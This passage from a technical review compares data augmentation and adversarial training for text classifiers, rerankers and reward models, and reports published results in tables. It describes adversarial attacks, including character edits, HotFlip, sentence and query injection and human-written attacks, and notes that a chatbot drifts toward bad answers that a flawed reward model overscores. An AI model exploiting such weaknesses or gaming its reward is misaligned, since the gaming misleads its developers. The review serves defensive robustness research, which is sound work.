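| SNLI 100% | 84.7 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| SciTail 1% | 65.8 | 82.2 | 88.3 |
| SciTail 10% | 70.8 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| SciTail 100% | 79.0 | 94.3 | 95.7 |

The BERT and MT-DNN figures come from development sets rather than test sets, but this explains little of the gap. BERT's test accuracy with full training data was 90.8% on SNLI and 92.0% on SciTail.

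With 1% of SNLI, replacing the classifier with BERT raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the rules had raised it by less than 3. BERT has probably already learned many of the facts that WordNet rules supply, such as that dogs are animals. MT-DNN, which had also trained on 393,000 labelled pairs from MultiNLI, reached 81.9% on SciTail with only 23 SciTail examples, compared with 51.2% for BERT. Developers short of labels should therefore look for a labelled dataset for a similar task before they write rules or train a generator.

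### New text or just more training

Generated examples can raise accuracy just because the classifier trains for longer. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested this by adding copies of the original examples. If copies raise accuracy as much as edited sentences do, the edits add no benefit beyond the extra training.

The experiments trained BERT on 10 or 20 labelled examples from each of five datasets, covering film reviews, irony in tweets (two versions), types of question and spoken commands. The learning rate was tuned, and training stopped after 50 passes without improvement. The rule-based methods were EDA, which randomly inserts, swaps or deletes words or replaces them with WordNet synonyms, and AEDA, which inserts random punctuation. The scores below are averages over the datasets and 15 runs, using accuracy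 for tasks with two labels and macro F1 for the others.

| Examples added | Score with 10 originals | Score with 20 originals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies of the originals | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| AEDA | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New texts by GPT-3.5, from a task description | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| New texts by GPT-3.5, from a description and three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
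| Real examples with human labels | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Piedboeuf and Langlais found that adding rule-edited examples or paraphrases improved accuracy no more than adding copies of the training examples. Only newly written texts clearly helped, and real examples helped more. Careful training without any added data also beat the baselines in earlier papers, in one case by 18 points, so longer training would probably have produced the gains attributed to augmentation in those papers. The same may be true of AdvEntuRe, because at α = 1 its classifier trains on twice as many examples per pass, and there was no control with copies.

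The effect varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For film reviews with 10 originals, GPT-3.5's new texts raised accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, while real reviews raised it only to 82.3%. For ironic tweets, GPT-3.5's texts lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.2%, as the model had trouble with irony and the tone of Twitter. A generator can supply knowledge that the original data lacks, but only for tasks it handles well.

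Developers may also have more labelled examples to train on than they think. In most of these experiments, several hundred labelled examples were used only for validation. When Piedboeuf and Langlais trained on those examples too, the average score without augmentation was 75.8, compared with 47.9 when they trained on the tiny set alone with no validation data. Adding copies of the training examples raised the score from 75.8 to 78.6, a larger gain than any rule or generator produced.

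### Large generators against small ones

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, found a clearer benefit from paraphrasing. They compared GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B with cheaper methods on six datasets of news, reviews and user requests, fine-tuning classifiers 267,300 times. They varied the number of original examples per label from 5 to 100 and generated up to 15 new texts for each.

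The three methods that the study compares with large generators also use learned models, though smaller ones. Two use BERT to predict words to insert or substitute, and the third is back-translation. The study therefore provides little evidence about WordNet synonyms or negation rules.

The main comparison is between paraphrases by the large models and insertions by BERT. The published table seems to count every tie twice, because all its tie counts are even and halving them gives each dataset the same total for every classifier. The table below uses the halved counts, summed over the six datasets. QLoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

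| Classifier and fine-tuning | Paraphrases better | No significant difference | Insertions better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, full | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| DistilBERT, QLoRA | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| BERT, full | 101 | 119 | 8 |
| BERT, QLoRA | 70 | 95 | 63 |
| RoBERTa, full | 51 | 152 | 25 |
| RoBERTa, QLoRA | 49 | 107 | 72 |

Paraphrases won 34% of the comparisons, insertions won 17%, and the rest were ties. The advantage of paraphrases was smallest for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier about 80% of the time, and largest where labels were scarcest. With 5 to 20 originals per label and full fine-tuning, paraphrases improved accuracy by 2% to 11% relative to insertions. With 30 or more originals per label, the range was 0.5% to 4%, and insertions won more often.

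These results conflict with those of Piedboeuf and Langlais, who found no benefit from GPT-3.5 paraphrases with 10 or 20 originals in total. Cegin and colleagues didn't test copies of the originals as a control, but extra training can't easily explain why paraphrases beat insertions, since both add text to the same originals. Label correctness may explain a little of the difference. In a manual check, all the paraphrases kept their label, compared with 95% to 97% of the texts with inserted or substituted words. Back-translated texts kept their label in 98% to 99% of cases, but about 80% of them were duplicates.

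Cegin and colleagues also estimated what it costs to write 15 new texts for each of 100 originals per label:

| Method | Time (minutes) | CO₂ (kg) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion by BERT | 40 | 0.047 | $0.30 |
| Substitution by BERT | 37 | 0.047 | $0.30 |
| Back-translation | 47 | 0.09 | $3 |
| Any method with a large model | 70 | 0.13 | $5 |

They conclude that the large models are worth the cost only with 5 to 20 originals per label. But the large models, at about 16 times the cost of BERT, add less than $5, so a developer building a single classifier can afford to choose by accuracy. Cost matters more with an adaptive generator such as DuoGuard's, which has to generate new data in every round.

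### Newer generators and uneven classes

The case for language models weakens further with a few thousand labels. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, trained DistilBERT on 5,000 examples from each of seven datasets, with one added example per original. Six methods used Llama 3.1 8B to write text. The others included EDA, AEDA and EmbSMOTE. EmbSMOTE picks a point between two texts of the same class in a space of sentence vectors and returns the nearest real training text, so it only repeats original examples.

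On film reviews, every method scored within about a point of training without augmentation. The methods differed more on datasets with many classes of uneven size. On a dataset with 13 emotions, macro F1 was 0.590 for EDA, 0.596 for AEDA and 0.597 for EmbSMOTE, but between 0.521 and 0.560 for the six language-model methods. According to Inoshita, *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which used the same collection of emotion data, also found that backtranslation and paraphrasing could match or beat texts written from scratch.

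Inoshita attributes the result to label correctness, because real texts certainly belong to their class and generated texts may not. This probably explains part of the gap between methods, but not why repeated texts beat no augmentation, which scored 0.460. All classifiers made three passes through their data, so those with added examples had twice as many updates, and the baseline may have needed more training.

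Inoshita then varied the amount of original data for the 13 emotions. CIEGAD, the most elaborate of the six methods, prompts the language model for texts that fall between or just beyond groups of similar examples, then uses a language model to grade them. The figures are macro F1 scores.

| Original examples | AEDA | EmbSMOTE | CIEGAD | Paraphrases by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
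| 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.184 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| 2,000 | 0.382 | 0.394 | 0.380 | 0.262 |
| 5,000 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

CIEGAD scored highest with 500 and 1,000 examples, but its lead over EmbSMOTE was smaller than the spread between runs. Its lead over AEDA at 1,000 examples is more convincing. Still, all of these classifiers scored too low to be usable. With 500 original examples, three training passes amount to fewer than 100 updates, so the low scores may reflect too little training as much as too little data.

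In a 5,000-example dataset labelled with 28 emotions, some emotions had as few as three examples. For six rare emotions, the rule-based methods, back-translation and EmbSMOTE all scored zero in every run, while CIEGAD occasionally reached an F1 between 0.07 and 0.33. Replacing Llama with the newer Qwen3 8B raised CIEGAD's overall macro F1 on this dataset from 0.229 to 0.281, which was no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE's 0.292. A stronger generator might do better, but Inoshita tested none larger than 8 billion parameters.

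One of the six methods, LLM2LLM, also responds to the classifier, by finding the examples that a small classifier gets wrong and prompting the language model for more like them. It does not update the language model. On the 28 emotions, its macro F1 of 0.203 was the lowest of the six. On the 13 emotions it scored 0.524, below plain paraphrasing at 0.557. The LLM2LLM paper had reported large gains with very little data, but Inoshita did not include the method in the tests with smaller training sets.

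## Whether the gains carry over to attacks not seen in training

A classifier trained on one kind of attack usually resists more attacks of that kind, as the sentiment classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues did with their 16 rules. Attackers can try other kinds, so a developer also needs to know the robust accuracy under attacks not seen in training.

### Tests that a shortcut can pass

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) showed that a classifier may need to learn very little to pass a test built from a template. They trained two entailment classifiers, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model, on MultiNLI, then fine-tuned them on small samples from tests that had lowered their accuracy. One test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis. Another adds "and false is not true", because classifiers tend to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Neither phrase changes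 the correct label.

After training on 100 examples from either test, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on ordinary pairs. A hundred examples are enough to learn to ignore a fixed phrase, but surely too few to learn how negation works. The test can't distinguish between these two kinds of learning, because all its examples contain the same phrase.

On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM again needed only 100 examples to close the gap, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses in this test contain "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those pairs are neutral. Three simple rules of this sort score above 80% without any arithmetic. ESIM had probably learned similar rules, which then lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off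 for RoBERTa on entailment from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered tests but worsened them on the original ones.

Training on examples perturbed by a rule can also fail to help much on test examples perturbed by the same rule. After training on misspelled words, neither classifier recovered much accuracy on them, and a version of ESIM that reads individual characters did no better.

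### A rule that taught more than itself

None of the rules in AdvEntuRe addresses the mistake about the red and blue boxes, where a classifier ignores word order. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried a rule that does in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. It pairs a sentence from MultiNLI with a version that swaps the subject and the object, and labels the pair neutral. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The rule applies whatever the verb is, so some labels are wrong.

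Min and colleagues added 1,215 of these pairs to the MultiNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture. They tested it on HANS, a set of pairs from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. BERT's accuracy on pairs with a plain subject-object swap rose from 19% to 100%. HANS also contains constructions for which there was no rule, and for these it has both pairs that are entailed and pairs that are not:

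| Construction | Accuracy when not entailed (%) | Accuracy when entailed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clause | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunction | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passive | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |

BERT became less likely to answer "entails", which explains part of the gain on pairs that are not entailed and all of the loss on pairs that are. Average accuracy across the two kinds of pairs still rose by 17 points for prepositional phrases and 20 for relative clauses, so BERT had learned something more general than the swap. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 84%.

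The gains did not extend to passive sentences. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", although the two nouns have changed places. After training on swaps, BERT rejected such pairs more often, and its average accuracy on passives fell below chance. Accuracy across all of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%, because many of its pairs test constructions on which the rule had little effect.

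Min and colleagues think that BERT already represents who did what to whom after pre-training, but that training on MultiNLI does too little to make it use this knowledge. The small number of examples needed supports this explanation. Adding 405 pairs made with the rule raised BERT's score on the word-overlap pairs that are not entailed from 28% to 71%, and adding 1,215 raised it to 73%. Sentences with randomly shuffled words brought no clear gain. If this explanation is right, the same rule would do little for the Decomposable Attention Model, which does not use word order.

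*Right for the Wrong Reasons* similarly reports that BERT trained on some of the HANS templates did better on certain templates missing from training, but fell back on word overlap for others.

### Leaving out one template or a whole class

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test for hate speech classifiers. It has 29 parts, grouped into 11 classes, and each part covers one kind of case, such as direct threats or harmless swearing. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on labelled tweets and then on HateCheck, leaving out a part, a class or a target group, such as Muslims or disabled people. Accuracy improved on the left-out parts and improved more on the left-out target groups, but it did not improve when they left out a whole class.

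Target groups are the easiest case, because the training data contains the same templates with other groups' names. The classifier even improved on a hateful tweet about men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover. Its probability for the correct label rose from 21% to 98%.

Performance on ordinary tweets fell, and one example suggests why. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a common way to evade filters, but no harmless sentences spaced this way. Before training on it, the classifier gave a polite plea for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters, a 98% probability of being non-hateful. After training, it gave the same plea 1%. A developer who adds disguised hateful text to the training data should also add harmless text disguised the same way. Zhu and colleagues likewise had to balance altered toxic comments with altered harmless ones.

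A later study, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured the same effect on sentiment classification. Part of the test suite there gives a label for each text. The rest only requires that an edit leave the prediction unchanged or move it in a certain direction. The study reports a mean that combines ordinary accuracy with the share of tests passed. Solving for the second quantity gives these approximate pass rates for BERT:

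| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | All kinds of test seen (%) | One kind left out (%) | One class left out (%) | One test format left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews only | 91.7 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Reviews, then tests | 82.3 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| Reviews, then reviews and tests together | 90.8 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |

The gain was 36 to 39 points on classes of test cases seen in training but 11 to 19 points on a class left out of training, so testing only on familiar classes would overstate the gain on new ones. Mixing the original reviews back into the training data preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary reviews. On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the gains on unfamiliar classes were much smaller, and only 7 of the 24 combinations of training data and method that Luz de Araujo and Roth tried produced a significant gain.

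The drop in the last column occurs because a classifier can pass tests that compare predictions before and after an edit by giving every text the same label. When these were the only tests left in training, one classifier labelled 95% of ordinary film-review sentences as negative.

The question task also shows that a template can make a classifier worse. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" don't. A classifier that has seen only the first kind of pair can learn that swapped names mean "same question" and get the second kind wrong. A classifier that has seen neither kind does better on both. Entailment rules carry the same risk, because a swap rule with a single label teaches the classifier to associate the swap with that label. Writing rules in contrasting pairs addresses this,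 because nearly identical wording then occurs with different labels and the classifier has to use the verb.

### Generators that imitate human attackers

Sinha and colleagues tested whether generated examples protect against attacks that people write. They used adversarial NLI, an entailment dataset that crowd workers built in three rounds. In each round, the workers wrote hypotheses that fooled the current classifier, and its developers trained a stronger one for the next round. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on SNLI and MultiNLI, then on the 16,946 attacks from round 1, and kept rounds 2 and 3 for testing.

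Both of their generators are versions of T5, a language model about as good at entailment as BERT-Large, so it had little extra knowledge to pass on. Direct imitation gives T5 the intended label as input. Imitation with controlled exploration steers T5 with a small classifier, taking ten gradient steps before each new word. The steered generator often recombines phrases from human attacks. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one attack about population growth in Nassau County and another about a mountain resort.

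They compared these generators with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which swap single words, and with CT-GAN, an adaptive generator. In each of ten cycles, they trained CT-GAN to write text that resembles round 1 and fools the classifier, then trained the classifier on that text. They also trained both imitation generators on SNLI and MultiNLI instead of the human attacks.

| Added to the human attacks from round 1 | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Correct labels (%) |
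|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | – |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 51 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 | – |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 | – |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 | – |
| Controlled imitation of ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 | – |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 39 |
| Controlled imitation of human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 78 |

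Only the generators that learned from human attacks clearly improved accuracy on later rounds. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so most of the other classifiers were no better than chance on those rounds. Even the best classifier got more than half of the later attacks wrong.

The rows for ordinary data are the most informative, because the generators are the same and only their training texts differ. Changing those texts made a difference of 10 to 11 points in round 2 and 6 to 11 in round 3. The advantage therefore comes largely from the generator's training texts rather than from its being a neural network. Some of that advantage may reflect subject matter instead of the attackers' tricks, since the premises in adversarial NLI resemble encyclopedia entries and many of those in SNLI are image captions. But TextFooler and BERT-Attack didn't help, even though they also started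 from the round 1 attacks.

CT-GAN also failed, even though it had both the human attacks and feedback from the classifier. It mostly copied phrases from the premise, which produces correct entailment examples but incorrect contradiction examples, so many of its labels were wrong. CT-GAN is only one weak adaptive generator from an older family of methods, but its failure shows that feedback can't make up for poor text. The two generators that worked received no feedback.

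Adding the 45,460 human attacks from round 2 to the training data raised accuracy on round 3 from 29.4% to 38.4%. Direct imitation of round 1 alone reached 40.2%, so on this test, generated text helped about as much as a second, larger round of human attacks. Combining the two sources helped more, and accuracy on round 3 reached 42.8% when the training data included both rounds and controlled imitation of both.

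### What the imitation results leave open

The gains came with a large loss of clean accuracy. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored 86% before training on any attacks, 77% after training on the human attacks and 66% after controlled imitation. On SNLI, the figures were 90%, 82% and 75%. The last stage of training contained no SNLI or MultiNLI examples. Mixing some back in might have prevented much of the loss, as it did in the sentiment experiments above, but Sinha and colleagues did not try it.

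The TextFooler classifier scored only 13% on SNLI and 7% on MultiNLI, far below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three labels. Wrong labels on half of the added examples can reduce a classifier to guessing, but scores this far below chance suggest a systematic fault in the training data or the set-up. Such a fault may partly explain TextFooler's poor results in the table, so BERT-Attack is probably the fairer example of word swaps.

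Neither label correctness nor the attack success rate predicted which examples would help. Among correctly labelled examples, those from TextFooler fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, compared with 76% for direct imitation and 78% for controlled imitation. Developers can improve a source by checking its labels, but to choose between sources they need to train on each and test on attacks from other sources.

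Gains were smaller in hate speech detection, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Controlled imitation raised it from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round the generator had learned from, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the two later rounds. With three runs and standard errors of about 0.02, the later gains could be due to chance. Direct imitation brought none. Word swaps helped slightly on the earlier round, perhaps because people had written half of it by making small changes to existing texts.

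Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks that the direct-imitation generator learned from. Accuracy on round 2 was 30.8% with 500 attacks and 36.5% with 1,024, compared with 32.5% without any generated examples. About a thousand human attacks therefore seem enough to train a useful generator. However, the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 human attacks, so the experiment does not show what a developer with only a thousand in total would gain.

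The largest limitation is that nobody wrote attacks against the finished classifiers. People wrote the attacks in rounds 2 and 3 to fool other models, before Sinha and colleagues began their work. New attackers who could test sentences on the final classifiers might quickly find different weaknesses.

### Simple edits against paraphrases

Tamber and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with simple string edits far ahead of text from a language model. They studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, such as rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. An attacker succeeds by altering an irrelevant passage until the reranker ranks it first.

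They trained separate copies of a reranker with 600 million parameters on five kinds of altered text:

- **String edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or repeat, delete or swap words.
- **HotFlip** uses gradients to choose a token to replace.
- **Noise** shifts the word vectors in a harmful direction.
- **Injection** inserts an unrelated sentence, or the search query itself, into the passage.
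- **Paraphrases** come from Gemma 3, a language model that received no feedback from the reranker.

Another copy was trained on everything except paraphrases. The attacks using string edits, HotFlip and a masked language model could make up to 512 successive changes, keeping the most promising variants at each step. The table gives the average number of changes these attacks needed, counting failures as 512, and the success rates of the two injection attacks.

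| Training | String edits needed | HotFlip swaps needed | Masked-model swaps needed | Sentence injection succeeds (%) | Query injection succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| String edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 |
| Noise | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 | 3.29 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1 | 2.57 |
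| All but paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Training on string edits more than doubled the average number of edits an attack needed. Part of the rise comes from failed attacks, whose share grew from 6% to 24%, but among successful attacks the average still rose from about 98 edits to 192. The training also helped against HotFlip and swaps by a masked language model, even though the reranker was trained on only one edit at a time. Training on paraphrases didn't help against any of the three attacks.

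Training on edits of any type did not protect the reranker against inserted sentences, and training on insertions did not protect it against edits. The combined training gave the broadest protection, although HotFlip training alone was better against HotFlip. Adversarial training did not reduce ordinary search quality, which was 61.5 on the study's average measure with ordinary training, 62.1 with string edits, 62.3 with paraphrases and 62.4 with the combination.

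These results are weaker evidence against generators than they may seem. The paraphrasing model was fixed, so the study doesn't test an adaptive generator. The training objectives also differed. Training on string edits penalized the reranker only when the altered text scored higher than the original, which is what an attacker tries to achieve, whereas training on paraphrases required it to give both texts the same score. All the attacks involved small edits or insertions, and paraphrase training might have helped more against an attack that reworded the whole passage.

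Whether training on one attack helps against another also depends on the type of model. Training on injections raised the number of string edits needed to fool reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, from 98 to 163, but slightly lowered the number for rerankers. Text classifiers could differ from both. Hundreds of random edits turn a passage into gibberish that is still irrelevant to the search query, but a film review edited that heavily may no longer have a correct label.

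In the studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Tamber and colleagues, training helped most against attacks that resembled the training examples, so their results don't contradict each other. Sinha and colleagues did not test their imitation-trained classifiers against TextFooler, and Tamber and colleagues used no human attackers. A classifier that faces both human attackers and automated attacks like TextFooler probably needs training examples that resemble each.

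### An attacker that adapts

Tamber and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacker responds to the finished reward model. Developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, adjusting it until its answers score higher. If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of bad answer, the chatbot will drift towards them, so it is in effect an adaptive generator that attacks the reward model.

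One chatbot was trained with an ordinary reward model and others with reward models that had undergone the combined adversarial training. A separate language model compared their answers. When training used the stronger of two penalties on drift, it rated the answers from the chatbot with the robust reward model better in 46.1% of cases and those from the ordinary version better in 39.9%, with the rest ties. The difference is modest but statistically significant.

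Even stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse on ordinary held-out data, but the chatbot trained with that reward model still won by 45.8% to 38.9%. Better accuracy on ordinary data can't explain that result, so some of the resistance to simple edits, noise and insertions must have carried over to an attacker that worked quite differently.

### How to test for transfer

A developer can measure transfer by leaving one family of attacks out of training and comparing the result with training on that family directly. Let $R_{A,B}$ be the robustness under attack $B$ after training on attack $A$, and $R_{0,B}$ the robustness without adversarial training. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

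$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{R_{A,B} - R_{0,B}}{R_{B,B} - R_{0,B}}.$$

Training the reranker on string edits produced 38% of the gain against HotFlip that training on HotFlip itself produced (44/116, from scores of 62 without adversarial training, 106 with string edits and 178 with HotFlip). Training on HotFlip produced 54% of the gain against string edits that training on string edits did. Training on paraphrases slightly reduced robustness to both attacks, by about 5% of the gain from training on the attack itself.

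The attacks used for training and testing have to come from sufficiently different families. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both replace single words, so training on one and testing on the other provides little evidence about robustness to inserted sentences or complete rewrites. The HateCheck results show how much this matters, since accuracy on the held-out cases improved when one kind of case was missing from training but not when its whole class was. If a developer has used the held-out family for any earlier decision, such as choosing a mixing ratio or a threshold, the final test needs a different family.

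Evaluations should run new attacks against the adversarially trained classifier. Reusing a stored set of attacks takes little compute and allows comparisons between papers, but the set contains inputs chosen because they fooled the old classifier. The search for new attacks also needs enough steps and candidates. Tamber and colleagues found that an attack limited to 128 steps, with fewer candidates at each step, made adversarial training look much more effective than an attack allowed 512 steps did. A plot of the success rate against the number of permitted edits shows whether a defence stops attacks or only forces them to use more edits.

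Some of the attacks should come from people. They can attack the old and new classifiers in random order, without knowing which is which, and see the classifier's decision after every attempt. Other people then need to check the true labels. With 300 attempts on each classifier, a fall in the success rate from 30% to 20% would be hard to explain by chance. Detecting a smaller difference takes more attempts. Attackers who have an hour to practise will also give a more realistic result than attackers who get a single try.

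Clean accuracy on every dataset the classifier is supposed to handle belongs in the same table as these results. In the adversarial NLI experiment, controlled imitation raised accuracy on the human attacks from round 2 by 11 points but lowered it on MultiNLI by the same amount. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on what share of the classifier's users are attackers.
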